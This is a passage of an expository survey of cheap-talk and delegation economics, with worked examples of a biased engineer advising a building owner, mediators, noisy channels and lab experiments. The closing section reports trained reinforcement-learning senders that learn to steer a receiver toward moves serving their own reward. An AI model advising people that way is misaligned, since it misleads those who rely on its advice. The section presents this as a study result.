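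Under the best cap with a bias of 0.1, an engineer who plans 6,000 square metres reveals that demand calls for 5,000. If the owner can still change the plans, she will want to cut 1,000 square metres. If he expects that, he will no longer choose 6,000, and they are back to cheap talk.

A principal may keep her promise not to overrule the agent in order to protect her reputation. Alonso and Matouschek consider a principal who faces a new agent in every period, where everyone learns the truth at the end of the period. If she overrules an agent, later agents will give her only ordinary cheap-talk advice. In the standard example with a bias of 0.1, overruling raises her payoff by 0.01 once and then lowers it by about 0.022 in every later period. She keeps her promise if she values the next period at least about 31 percent as much as the present one. With a bias of 0.25, the threshold is 60 percent.

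A less patient owner can still make smaller promises. Suppose the engineers trust her to accept up to 200 square metres more than she would like. She can then add 200 to whatever she would otherwise build after each message, and an engineer with a bias of 1,000 communicates as if his bias were 800. He can now distinguish three intervals instead of two, and her loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0267. If she cannot credibly promise even this much but can permanently hand over the decision, she may do best to let the engineer choose freely, because she then has no promise to break.

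In *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*, Krishna and Morgan (2004) study a principal who can commit to paying the agent for particular reports, but not to a decision. After hearing the report, she takes whatever action suits her best. She can still get complete honesty by paying for it. In the standard example, her payment for a report of *x* is 2*b*(1 − *x*), in the same units as the losses. Exaggerating reduces the engineer's payment by exactly enough to offset what he gains from a larger building. But the payment averages *b*, so with a bias of 0.1 it is more than the 0.083 she would lose by knowing nothing.

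Krishna and Morgan prove that paying for complete honesty is never worthwhile. The best contract pays only for low reports, and in the standard example it pays in at most a quarter of cases. With a bias of 0.1, the owner pays for exact reports of demand below 2,000 square metres. Above that, she pays nothing, and the engineer tells her only whether demand is above or below 4,000. Her total loss, including the payments, is 0.0247.

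At this bias, an owner who can neither pay for advice nor commit to a decision loses 0.0308. Her loss falls to 0.0247 if she can only pay, and to 0.0087 if she can only commit. If she can do both, the best contract keeps the cap at 1 − *b* and uses payments only at the bottom of the range, and her loss is 0.0085. Being able to pay therefore adds almost nothing once she can commit. Even letting the agent decide without limits is better for her than paying for advice, unless the bias is above about 0.244.

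The result depends on payments going only from the principal to the agent. Foerster and Habermacher (2025), in *Authority, communication, and internal markets*, let the agent charge a fee or pay the principal, and find that the parties then choose the arrangement with the highest combined payoff. This can move them from central control to delegation. With a bias of 0.4, for instance, the owner loses 0.0833 and the engineer loses 0.2433 if she decides alone. If he decides freely, she loses 0.16 and he loses nothing, so he could easily compensate her for giving up control.

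### When a closer ally is worse

In the standard example, if the agent already knows the truth, the principal always wants the agent's bias to be as small as possible. This can change when the agent has to work to learn the truth. Aghion and Tirole argue in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* that giving an agent more authority encourages initiative but reduces the principal's control. The principal then has to consider how her limits affect both what the agent chooses to learn and how he uses it.

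In Ball and Gao's model, the engineer initially knows nothing about demand. He chooses how hard to investigate, and more effort gives him a better chance of learning the exact truth. If he fails, he builds the size that seems best on average. The owner can make failure worse for him by forbidding sizes around that one. Earlier work by Dezső Szalay showed that such a gap in the permitted sizes can be worthwhile even when the agent has no bias.

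Forbidding the safe choice also hurts the owner, because she and an unbiased engineer who has learned nothing would both prefer to build 5,000 square metres. If she forbids everything between 4,000 and 6,000, such an engineer must build 1,000 more or less than that, which raises her expected loss and his by 0.01 each.

Now suppose his bias is 100 square metres. His safe choice is 5,100, so she can forbid sizes between 4,100 and 6,100. Both ends are equally bad for him, and by assumption he picks the lower one when indifferent, which is only 900 square metres less than she would like. Her extra loss when he fails is 0.0081, which is 0.0019 less than without the bias. When he succeeds, his bias adds only about 0.0001 to her loss. His incentive to investigate is essentially unchanged.

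The saving is roughly proportional to the bias, while the harm is proportional to its square, so a small enough bias can help her. Ball and Gao prove that the principal prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one when the effort needed to learn falls within a certain range. Failure must be reasonably common for this advantage to exist, because an engineer who almost always succeeds rarely has to make the safe choice. If learning takes a great deal of effort, she may even allow one action that both consider too high for any possible truth. The agent uses it only when he learns that the truth is very high, and the option encourages him to investigate.

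Disagreement about the facts can have a similar effect. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) describes a president choosing a minister to decide between two policies. Everyone wants the policy that is right for the circumstances, but they disagree about how likely each is to be right. The minister can investigate before deciding, but doing so takes effort.

Suppose the right policy is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and investigating which is right lowers the minister's payoff by 0.3. The president is 80 percent sure that policy R is right. If the minister agrees with her, investigating would raise the expected value of his choice by only 0.2, so he chooses R without investigating, and she expects a payoff of 0.8. If he thinks the policies are equally likely to be right, the increase is 0.5, so he investigates, always chooses correctly and gives her a payoff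 of 1.

The president benefits partly because the minister bears the cost of the investigation. By her own beliefs, it costs 0.3 and has a benefit of only 0.2, so she would not want it if she had to bear that cost herself. The argument is therefore strongest when the cost is the expert's mental effort, as Ilinov and colleagues suggest, and weaker when the money comes from her budget.

In this example the minister learns everything or nothing, so an undecided minister is always at least as good for the president as any other. In the main model he can choose what to investigate and how thoroughly, and his initial opinion affects both what he looks for and what he decides. The president does best with a minister who leans the same way as she does, but less strongly, whether he makes the decision or only recommends one. Choosing such a minister is typically better for her than restricting the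 options of one who shares her views.

A decision maker can also have reason to keep the decision because doing so changes what the expert chooses to learn. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, Deimen and Szalay (2016) study an expert who can investigate his own ideal action or the decision maker's, when the two are only partly related. If he makes the decision, he learns only about his own ideal action. If he has to persuade her, he looks for information useful to both of them, because he knows she will discount advice based on his own interests. Dessein's comparison leaves out this advantage of asking for advice, because his agent already knows everything before the principal chooses whether to delegate.

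## A decision maker who gains when the adviser knows or says less

When the owner keeps the decision and an engineer with a bias of 0.1 knows demand exactly, he can credibly tell her only whether demand is above or below 3,000 square metres. Her expected loss is then 0.0308, which she can cut by about nine-tenths if she can limit what he knows.

### Keeping detail from the adviser

Suppose the engineer learns about demand from a market survey that only he can interpret, but the owner pays for it and decides how detailed it is. She orders one that shows only which fifth of the range demand falls in. If she believes his report, she builds to the midpoint of that fifth, which is 1,000, 3,000, 5,000, 7,000 or 9,000 square metres.

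An engineer who learns that demand is in the lowest fifth expects it to call for 1,000, so he would like 2,000. Telling the truth gets him 1,000 and claiming the next fifth gets him 3,000, which are equally far from what he wants, so he has no reason to lie. The same holds in every other fifth, because neighbouring midpoints are 0.2 apart, exactly twice his bias. The owner's expected loss is 0.2²/12, or 1/300, about what she would lose with a fully informed engineer whose bias was only 0.01. The engineer's expected loss also falls, from 0.0408 to 0.0133.

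This works because an engineer who knows only the fifth can't lie just when it helps him. If *t* is in the lowest fifth, claiming the next fifth reduces the engineer's loss by 0.4*t* − 0.04, so he gains if *t* is above 0.1 and is worse off if it is below. An engineer who knows *t* exactly therefore lies in the upper half of the fifth and tells the truth in the lower half. One who knows only the fifth has to lie throughout it or not at all, and on average lying gains him nothing.

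In general, he is honest if the average values of the truth in neighbouring intervals are at least 2*b* apart. With a bias of 0.25, the owner can let him learn only which half of the range demand is in. The midpoints of the halves are 0.5 apart, so he reports honestly, and her loss falls from 0.0833 to 0.0208. If he knew demand exactly, he could not credibly tell her anything about it.

In both examples the adviser is only just willing to be honest, but the owner can make him strictly prefer honesty with little added loss. For example, if his bias is 0.1 and the survey shows only which quarter of the range the true value is in, he strictly prefers to tell the truth and her loss is still only 0.0052.

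Equal intervals are not always best. With a bias *b* of 0.2, a survey that splits the range into halves gives the decision maker a loss of 0.0208. One that splits it into the bottom fifth, the middle three fifths and the top fifth gives her a slightly smaller loss of 0.0193. With a bias above 0.25, no survey of this kind helps, because any report that divides the possible truths into two groups leaves the groups' averages at most 0.5 apart, which is less than 2*b*.

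Fischer and Stocken (2001), in *Imperfect Information and Credible Communication*, showed that a better-informed sender does not always communicate better information. The quality of what he communicates is highest when his own information is imperfect. Ivanov (2010), in *Informational control and organizational design*, studied a principal who restricts the precision of an expert's information without learning its content, and found that this reverses Dessein's result. When preferences are fairly close, such a principal does better by asking for advice than by letting a fully informed expert decide. With a bias of 0.1, the owner loses 0.0033 with the coarse survey, 0.0087 under the best cap, and 0.01 if a fully informed engineer decides freely.

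The coarse survey helps the owner because she makes the decision herself. If the engineer learned only which fifth of the range applied and could then decide freely, he would build 1,000 square metres above the midpoint of that fifth, and her loss would be 0.0133. An owner who plans to let him decide should therefore let him learn everything.

She must also be able to control what he sees. If he secretly obtained the exact figure while she still believed his reports, he could cut his expected loss from 0.0133 to 0.0053 by always naming the fifth that suits him best. If she can't rule this out, she will expect it, and his reports will again distinguish only two intervals, leaving her with an expected loss of 0.0308. So before the survey, he too would prefer to be kept from seeing the detailed figures.

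An adviser might even choose to learn less himself. In *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (Lyu and Suen, 2022), the sender publicly commits to an investigation, sees the result privately and then reports it by cheap talk. The model has only two possible truths but allows almost any preferences, and learning more can reduce the sender's own equilibrium payoff. In the standard example, when the owner acts on the engineer's advice, his expected loss is always hers plus *b*², so he would commission the same survey as she would.

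### Letters that sometimes go astray

If the owner can't keep the engineer from learning the truth, she may still gain from an unreliable channel between them. Suppose he writes to her through a postal service that loses one letter in 126. He sends nothing if demand is below 400 square metres, writes "medium" if it is between 400 and 3,200, and writes "large" if it is above 3,200.

When a letter arrives, the owner builds the midpoint of the range it names, 1,800 or 6,600 square metres. When none arrives, demand is probably tiny, but a letter may have gone missing, so her best estimate is 1,000 instead of the 200 she would build if she trusted the post completely. An engineer who sees no demand wants exactly 1,000, so he is happy to stay silent. One who sees demand of 400 wants 1,400, which is halfway between 1,000 and 1,800, so he is indifferent between staying silent and naming the lower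 range. One who sees 3,200 wants 4,200, which is halfway between 1,800 and 6,600, so he is indifferent between the two letters, and nobody gains by departing from the plan.

This example comes from *Noisy talk* by Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007). In their version, the owner sometimes receives a random message that she cannot tell from a real one, but they point out that losing messages has the same effect. Her expected loss is 0.0300, compared with 0.0308 when every message arrives. The same three-way reports without errors would reduce her loss to 0.0280, but the engineer would not report this way if there were no errors. The missing information raises the loss from 0.0280 to 0.0285, and her uncertainty about whether an error has occurred raises it to 0.0300.

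The gain is tiny here but larger when interests are further apart. With a bias of 0.25, the best error rate is one in ten. The engineer then writes only if demand is above about 1,667 square metres, and the owner's loss falls from 0.0833 to 0.0625. Blume and colleagues show that for any bias between 1/4 and 1/2, where reliable cheap talk conveys nothing, every error rate strictly between 0 and 1 allows some communication and benefits both parties. For smaller biases, a small enough error rate helps except at isolated values of the bias, such as 1/8 and 1/18.

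They credit the idea to Roger Myerson, who described a game in which one player sends another a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases it in only one of two situations. If it arrives, the receiver knows which situation they are in, and if it doesn't, he can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. Both players do better than they would with a reliable messenger, because the receiver could then infer the other situation whenever no message came, and the sender would not cooperate.

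### A go-between who adds noise

The owner and engineer could also hire a mediator. The engineer reports privately to the mediator, who recommends a size to the owner, who remains free to ignore it. In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) worked out the most that any such arrangement can achieve in the standard example.

Let *L*(*t*) be the engineer's expected loss when the truth is *t*, and *ā*(*t*) the average action that follows his report. He picks the best report for himself at every *t*, so a small rise in *t* changes his expected loss only by moving his ideal action. This gives

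$$L(t)=L(0)+2\int_0^t\left(s+b-\bar a(s)\right)ds.$$

The owner always chooses the average truth given what she has heard. The average action is therefore 1/2, and her expected loss, *R*, is 1/3 minus the average of *t* times *ā*(*t*). The engineer's expected loss is *R* + *b*², as before. Averaging the equation over *t* and substituting gives

$$R=\frac{b(1-b)+L(0)}{3}.$$

*L*(0) can't be negative, so no mediator can bring the owner's loss below *b*(1 − *b*)/3. A mediator reaches that limit exactly when an engineer who sees no demand gets the size he wants. With a bias of 0.1, that engineer wants 1,000 square metres. Ordinary cheap talk gives him 1,500, so *L*(0) is 0.0025 and the owner loses 0.0308. The unreliable post gives him 1,000, so it does as well as the best mediator. Blume and colleagues show that, with the right error rate, the post reaches the limit for every bias below 1/2.

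| Bias | Full knowledge, direct advice | Full knowledge, best mediator | Full knowledge, best cap | Equal intervals known | Owner's loss with this coarse knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0023 | 10 | 0.0008 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0087 | 5 | 0.0033 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 | 2 | 0.0208 |

A mediator who tells the owner only which fifth the engineer's report falls in doesn't provide the same benefit as the coarse survey. An engineer who sees demand for 1,900 square metres would report 2,100 to get into the next fifth. The survey works because the engineer doesn't know where in the fifth demand lies, but with a mediator he still knows. As Goltsman and colleagues explain, a mediator who only relays or censors reports adds nothing, because the engineer could censor them himself. A useful mediator must sometimes choose recommendations at random.

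For biases up to 1/8, the parties can produce the randomness they need themselves in two rounds of conversation. Goltsman and colleagues show that a scheme devised by Krishna and Morgan does as well as the best possible mediator. With a bias of 0.1, the engineer first says whether demand is below 2,000 square metres. At the same moment, each party names a number from 1 to 9. The remainder after dividing the sum by 9 serves as a lottery that neither can control.

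If the engineer says that demand is below 2,000, the owner builds 1,000. If he says it is higher, the conversation ends four times in nine and she builds 6,000. The other five times, he also tells her whether demand is above 4,000, and she builds 7,000 if it is and 3,000 if it isn't. An engineer who sees exactly 2,000 wants 3,000. Saying "higher" might get him that, but it also risks 6,000, so he is equally willing to say "below 2,000" and get 1,000. The owner's expected loss is exactly 0.03. For biases between 1/8 and 1/2, no conversation with a fixed number of rounds does as well as the best mediator.

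Randomness no longer helps the owner if the parties must obey the third party's decision. Goltsman and colleagues prove that the best rule is then the cap at 1 − *b*, even when random rules are allowed. Any randomness would hurt her more than she would gain from sizes closer to her own ideal.

A decision maker can also benefit from limiting how clearly she sees the sender's actions when he communicates through them instead of through cheap talk. *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer 2020) gives the example of a chief operations officer who wants to close a branch if it is not viable, and thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it is viable. The branch manager knows whether it is. He would rather invest only in a viable branch, but above all he wants to keep it open. If the officer can see whether he invests, he makes the same choice whether or not the branch is viable, so she learns nothing.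 She keeps the branch open and is right two times in three.

Now suppose she hears only from a middle manager, who says "bad" half the time when the branch manager does not invest and "fine" otherwise. The manager of a hopeless branch can then save money by not investing and take an even chance of closure, which he finds no worse than investing and staying open. The officer closes the branch when she hears "bad" and is right five times in six. Whitmeyer proves that when the decision maker has two possible actions and cares about the message only for its information, the right amount of blurring does as well for her as a binding promise about how she will respond to each message. The blurring works only if she cannot check the investment records herself.

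These arrangements suit both parties if they choose them in advance. Salamanca's *Mediation Design by an Informed Party* covers the case where the expert chooses the mediator after learning the truth. The choice may then reveal some of what the expert knows, and a decision maker who draws conclusions from it may stop following the recommendations. To avoid this, the expert has to pick the same mediator whatever the truth is, even though the expert's preferred mediator depends on the truth. With two possible truths, Salamanca's model has many equilibria in some cases, whereas the problem of choosing in advance almost always has a single solution.

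### Advisers who choose what to learn

Often only the adviser controls what he studies. Suppose the engineer pays for the survey himself and the owner can't see how detailed it is. Pei (2015), in *Communication with endogenous information acquisition*, proves that the engineer then tells her everything he learns, provided he doesn't choose his survey at random. If he meant to send the same message after two different findings, he could have bought a cheaper survey that didn't distinguish them, and the owner would have acted the same way. The proof requires that every less detailed survey be available and cost less.

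It may seem that the owner has now solved her problem, but his candour need not help her. In Pei's main example, a survey that divides the range into intervals costs a constant *c* times one minus the sum of their cubed widths. The engineer's best choice of boundaries then makes each interval longer than the one before by

$$\frac{4b}{1-12c},$$

compared with 4*b* when he knows everything. A small cost makes the intervals more unequal, because uneven surveys are cheaper. If *c* is above 1/12, the difference is negative, so the intervals get shorter and he is more precise about high demand than low demand. Pei calls this "reverse informativeness". But informative equilibria exist only if *c* is at most 1/6, and over that whole range neighbouring widths differ by at least 4*b*. The owner therefore never does better than with a fully informed engineer. With a bias of 0.1 and *c* equal to 0.15,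 for example, he finds out only whether demand is above 7,500 square metres, and she loses 0.0365. He no longer shades his reports, but he chooses what to investigate with his own interests in mind.

Pei's argument fails if the owner can see which survey he bought, because buying a less detailed one would then change how she responds to his reports. He might therefore buy details that he can't credibly pass on. But being watched can also improve his choice of what to study. In Deimen and Szalay's model, the expert has to persuade the decision maker. When extreme disagreement is likely, he learns her ideal action perfectly and chooses to stay partly ignorant of his own.

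This works only if she can observe what he studies. Deimen and Szalay have in mind an in-house consultant whose employer can easily check which files he requests. If his research were hidden, he would go back to studying what he himself wants, and she would discount his advice again. He would therefore let her observe his research if he could.

### When the decision maker's own information does harm

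An owner who gets poor advice can end up worse off by gathering facts of her own, as Moreno de Barreda (2024) shows in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*. In a simple example, demand calls for zero, 5,000 or 10,000 square metres with equal probability, and the engineer wants 3,333 more than the owner does. If she has only his advice, he can credibly tell her whether there is any demand. When there is none, telling the truth gets him zero square metres and lying gets him 7,500. He prefers the truth because zero is closer to the 3,333 he wants. Her expected loss is 0.0417.

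The owner now gets a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time and never confuses the lowest level of demand with the highest. An engineer who sees no demand knows that the owner's signal will probably be low. If he claims that there is some demand, she will combine his claim with her signal and usually build 5,000 instead of 7,500. That is much closer to what he wants, so he lies. She can no longer trust his reports, so she relies on her signal alone, and her expected loss is 0.0706.

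The signal harms her because the engineer expects her to see it, as with the duopolist who sees a rival's output. If she could see it without the engineer suspecting, he would keep reporting honestly, and her loss would fall to 0.0278. She would like to promise not to look, but he has no reason to believe her, because once he has reported, looking can only help her.

Moreno de Barreda identifies two opposing effects of the owner's information. It makes vague or false reports less risky for the engineer, because it pulls the owner's action back towards the truth. But it also makes her reaction harder to predict, which a risk-averse engineer dislikes, especially after a vague report. In the main model, where the truth can be any number from 0 to 1 and the owner's errors are symmetric, the first effect is stronger. For any bias, communication ends altogether if the owner's signal is precise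 enough. Lost letters had the opposite effect because the losses were unrelated to the level of demand.

A decision maker's own information can make the advice she gets worse without leaving her worse off. Moreno de Barreda cites a model by Ernest Lai in which the decision maker already knows whether the truth is above or below some cutoff. The expert tells her less than he would tell someone who knew nothing, but she still does better on average than she would without that knowledge.

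## What people and trained programs do in the adviser game

Experimenters test Crawford and Sobel's model with randomly drawn numbers instead of warehouses. They set and announce the payoffs, so both players know the bias exactly, as the model assumes.

### Testing the basic prediction

*An experimental study of strategic information transmission* (Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji, 1995) pioneered direct tests of the model. The drawn number and the action could each be 1, 2, 3 or 4. Each session had four pairs of players, and each pair played three rounds together. As preferences diverged, the messages became less informative and the action matched the number less often. The drop in matches showed only weakly between neighbouring levels of bias, but much more clearly between levels further apart. The equilibrium that both sides prefer in advance, which Crawford and Sobel favoured, did not explain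 the results, but the players grouped their messages much as it predicts.

This design makes it hard to tell trust from indifference. A receiver who has learned nothing does equally well with 2 or 3. If she breaks the tie by following the sender whenever he says 2 or 3, half the time she looks as if she believes him. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, pointed this out and changed the game to avoid it. They drew the number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and let the receiver choose any whole number from 1 to 9, so that a receiver who knows nothing has one best action, 5. They also never paired the same two people twice, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner.

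The receiver earned 110 points minus a penalty, which was the distance between her action and the number, raised to the power 1.4 and then multiplied by 10. The sender's payoff used the same formula, except that his ideal action was the number plus the bias. The three main sessions had 92 participants, mostly undergraduates in Los Angeles. One group of 28 played 21 rounds covering all four biases, a group of 32 played 31 rounds with a bias of 4, and another 32 played 20 rounds with a bias of 2.

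When the adviser's bias is 0.5, full honesty is an equilibrium because the possible numbers are 2 apart. At a bias of 1.2, he can credibly reveal at most whether the number is 3 or less. At a bias of 2, he can reveal only whether it is 1, and at a bias of 4 he can reveal nothing.

Cai and Wang measured information with correlations, which are 0 when two quantities are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly. Each cell below gives the prediction first, then the observed figure.

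| Bias | Number and message | Message and action | Number and action | Receiver's average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 110.0 / 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 95.4 / 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 | 87.4 / 83.7 |
| 4 | 0.00 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.54 | 0.00 / 0.21 | 71.6 / 65.8 |

Every observed correlation falls as the bias rises, so the direction of the effect is right. The levels are another matter.

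### Telling too much and believing too much

With a bias of 4, the messages should carry no information in equilibrium. Senders said "9" in 332 of 580 rounds, but their other messages revealed a lot about the number. When a sender said "5", the number was 1 in 44 percent of cases and above 5 in only 11 percent. The number averaged 3.25 when the sender said "5" and 5.96 when the sender said "9". Receivers understood that senders exaggerate, but they didn't discount enough. They chose 4.29 on average after a "5" and 6.61 after a "9". Economists call this over-communication, which means that senders reveal more than they should in equilibrium and receivers rely on the messages more than they should.

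The evidence for over-communication is weaker at the middle biases than the table suggests. Cai and Wang's predictions assume that a sender who groups several numbers together names one of them at random. If he instead used one fixed message for each group, the predicted correlation between number and message would be 0.87 at a bias of 1.2 and 0.71 at a bias of 2, close to the 0.90 and 0.73 they observed. Over-communication is unmistakable at a bias of 4, because the predicted correlation there is zero under either convention.

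The extra talk did not help receivers in these sessions. With a bias of 4, a receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 could expect 71.6 points, but receivers averaged 65.8. Senders averaged 36.9 instead of the predicted 29.5. For the session with 31 rounds, Cai and Wang calculated that a receiver who believed every message would have earned 58.2 points, and one who responded in the best possible way to what senders actually said would have earned 76.6. A receiver who knew the number would earn 110, so the best use of the messages would have added only about an eighth of what knowing the number adds over ignoring them. Receivers lost more by trusting the messages too much than they could have gained by responding to them in the best way.

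This loss disappeared in a further session with a gentler penalty for misses, where receivers did slightly better than predicted at biases of 1.2 and 2, and about as well as predicted at 4. To test whether receivers were simply deferring to an expert, Cai and Wang also gave senders a signal that was sometimes wrong. Over-communication continued, but the signal was still right more than nine times in ten, so it may not have reduced deference much.

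### A few steps of reasoning

One explanation is that people think only a few steps ahead. Cai and Wang took the idea from Vincent Crawford, who proposed that reasoning about messages starts from their literal meaning. With a bias of 4, the simplest sender tells the truth and the simplest receiver believes him. A sender who expects to be believed adds 4 to the number he saw, or says "9" if the total is more than 9. A receiver who expects this treats a "5" as a 1 and a "7" as a 3. A sender who expects such a receiver says "9" whatever number he saw, and a receiver who expects that ignores him and chooses 5. A pair who both reason this far end up at the babbling equilibrium, unlike a pair who stop earlier.

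Cai and Wang classified the 32 people in the long session by how they played each role. As senders, 2 were honest, 8 added the bias, 10 always said "9", 4 responded as well as possible to what receivers actually did, and 8 fitted no pattern. As receivers, 3 believed what they heard, 3 subtracted the bias, 11 always chose 5, 9 responded as well as possible to what senders actually did, and 6 fitted no pattern.

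This mixture helps explain why average payoffs were fairly close to the predictions even though so few people played the equilibrium. A sender who exaggerates to a believing receiver gains at the receiver's expense. When an honest sender meets a receiver who subtracts 4, both do badly. These gains and losses partly cancel over many random pairings, so payoffs close to the predictions are poor evidence that people behave as the theory says.

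The explanation fits the data well, but to reproduce the observed correlations, Cai and Wang had to assume that the people they couldn't classify were honest half the time and acted at random otherwise. They also tried another model, quantal response equilibrium, in which people hold correct beliefs about each other but sometimes make mistakes, and make them less often when more points are at stake. Its predicted correlations were also close to the observed ones, but it predicted that senders would earn 23.5 points on average, and they actually earned 37.4.

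### Do people just dislike lying?

Senders may understand the game but not want to lie. Uri Gneezy found in 2005 that people will give up money to avoid telling a lie, even when the lie and an honest alternative would lead to the same division of money. A dislike of lying could explain why senders reveal too much, but it doesn't easily explain why Cai and Wang's receivers discounted the messages too little. A receiver who understood that senders exaggerate less than the theory predicts because lying bothers them would discount by the right amount, so at least some of these receivers misjudged the senders' behavior.

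Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, recorded where senders looked on the screen to study how they reasoned. The number ran from 1 to 5, the bias was 0, 1 or 2, and each sender played 45 rounds with changing partners. The screen showed both players' payoffs for every number and action but not the bias, which senders had to work out. At biases of 0, 1 and 2, the correlation between number and action was 0.86, 0.49 and 0.32, compared with predictions of 1, 0.65 and 0.

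Senders spent about five times as long on the row of payoffs for the true number as on each of the other rows. The receiver doesn't know which row is the true one, so a sender who put himself in her position would have studied the others too. Senders' gaze tended to match their messages. Those whose messages suggested one step of reasoning looked mostly at the payoffs that one step requires, and those who seemed to take two steps looked further along the row. The gaze of five of the six senders in these two groups best fitted their own group's pattern, but six people is a very small sample.

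Pupils widen when people are under stress or thinking hard. Just after senders with a bias of 1 or 2 made their choice, their pupils were about 2 percent larger for each unit by which the message departed from the truth. Either guilt or mental effort could cause this. Wang and colleagues leaned towards effort because, at a bias of 2, senders who looked more at the receiver's payoffs lied more, with an average lie of 0.88 compared with 0.71 for those who looked less. This is evidence against guilt about the receiver's losses, but weaker evidence against a dislike of lying itself, which need not involve her payoffs. Senders also had to consult her payoffs to find the bias, so those who looked longest may just have been calculating more carefully.

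The gaze data could also have exposed the lies. At a bias of 2, receivers missed the true number 78 percent of the time. A statistical model that combined the message with the sender's gaze missed it only 38 percent of the time, and following its predictions would have raised a receiver's average from 80.9 points to 98.0. The senders didn't know that anyone would use their gaze this way. If they had, they could have looked at the wrong row on purpose.

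Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, tried to separate the two explanations with 240 students in Hong Kong. In their main game, a computer picks blue or green and shows the sender which. If the colour is blue, action X gives both players 80 points. If it is green, action Y gives the receiver 80 and the sender 10, while X would give the sender 30. Action Z gives both players 50 whatever the colour. In equilibrium, the receiver learns nothing, chooses Z and gets 50. In the experiment, receivers averaged 57.6 points.

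When the colour was blue, senders said "blue" 93 percent of the time. When it was green, they said "green" only 4 percent of the time, "blue" 43 percent and "either blue or green" 53 percent. This last message is true, but it is also the most profitable one if the receiver takes messages at face value, because she will respond with Z. Saying "blue" when the colour is blue is most profitable for the same reason. Senders who expected to be believed therefore had selfish reasons to tell the truth.

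Of the 240 students, 160 played this game in teams of two and had to explain their thinking to a teammate. The vast majority of senders did what was best for themselves, given how they said they expected receivers to respond. The same students also reported dice rolls for money, with no receiver involved, and their honesty there did little to predict their honesty in the game. Senders also behaved no differently when they knew that a round counted towards the receivers' pay. Truth and self-interest coincide so often in this game that the messages alone could not show which one senders were following. The expectations and the dice rolls are fairly strong evidence that limited reasoning is the main cause.

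Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, had the same students in Taiwan play a version with five possible numbers and another with three. They found over-communication again, but play was closer to equilibrium in the three-number version. This gives some further support to the idea that over-communication comes from mistakes in reasoning. People should make fewer mistakes in an easier game, whereas it's less obvious why they would mind lying less.

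### Does experience help?

Over-communication did not fade with practice in Cai and Wang's long session, which is evidence against slow learning as the cause. The correlation between number and message rose from 0.24 in the first five rounds to 0.34 in the last six, further from the predicted zero. But participants saw only the results of their own games, half of which they played as sender and half as receiver, so they had little to learn from.

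Players with more feedback do seem to learn. Cai and Wang contrast their results with an experiment by Andreas Blume and three co-authors, who ran 60 rounds and showed everyone a summary of what other pairs had done. Over time, senders revealed less and receivers became less gullible. *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) reports that exaggeration also grew over time when two senders with private preferences addressed one receiver. Learning is therefore better seen as reducing over-communication under the right conditions than as explaining why people over-communicate at first.

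People may share more information when they keep the same partner. Wang and colleagues also had 12 fixed pairs play 45 rounds, with the bias shown on the screen. At a bias of 2, the correlation between the number and the message was about 0.5, compared with 0.34 among people who changed partners.

Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, describe 25 years of such experiments as supporting the prediction that information falls as preferences diverge, but giving little or no support to the main equilibrium prediction about messages and actions. That is a fair description of how people talk, but the theory does better at predicting how much a receiver can gain from advice. It predicts that advice becomes worthless when the bias is large enough. At a bias of 4, the advice was worth an eighth as much as full knowledge to a receiver who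 interpreted it perfectly, and the average receiver did worse than with no advice.

### Do principals let go?

Advice was not much more useful to Cai and Wang's receivers than the theory predicts, so the theoretical case for an owner to delegate decisions rather than rely on advice still stands. Yet people seem reluctant to delegate. In *The Lure of Authority*, by Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening (2013), principals could keep or give away the right to choose a project, and both parties could work to find out which project was best. Principals often kept control when delegating would have earned them more.

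Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's managers had to delegate and could decide only how much to forbid. They made the opposite mistake and forbade too little. People can be reluctant to give up the final say and still allow too much once they no longer have it. Both experiments can be interpreted in more than one way, because a manager who permits an extra project may expect workers to be less selfish than the theory assumes.

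### Programs that learn to advise

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, replaced the people with programs that learn by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. The receiver moves around a ten-by-ten grid and earns a point for each apple it collects but nothing for diamonds. It sees only nearby squares, while the sender sees the whole grid and suggests every move. Sreenivas and Larson varied what the sender was rewarded for, starting with apples alone, then mixtures of apples and diamonds, then diamonds alone, and finally added a penalty for apples.

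The receiver's average reward fell as the sender's interests diverged from its own, but even self-serving advice was better than none. When the receiver could see one square in each direction, it averaged 53.7 with identical interests, 33.2 when the sender gained equally from apples and diamonds, −6.3 when the sender gained only from diamonds, and −20.8 without advice. When it could see five squares, the corresponding averages were 53.7, 46.6, 35.3 and 11.7.

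As in cheap talk, advice gets worse as interests diverge, but for a different reason. At the start of each episode, the sender commits to a probability of recommending the receiver's best move, and otherwise recommends its own. The receiver can trust this commitment, so the sender needs to be only helpful enough that the receiver does better by listening. When the receiver had a narrow view, it had no good alternative to the advice, and the sender usually learned to recommend only the moves that suited itself. When the receiver had a wider view, the sender typically had to recommend the receiver's best move more often, though it did so less as their interests diverged. In Moreno de Barreda's cheap-talk model, by contrast, the receiver's own information makes the adviser less honest.

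Sreenivas and Larson also let the sender charge a share of the receiver's reward. This could improve the advice without helping the receiver. With the narrow view and a sender that gained more from diamonds than from apples, charging increased the apples the receiver collected per episode from 31 to 46 but reduced its reward after payment from 11.0 to 3.8.

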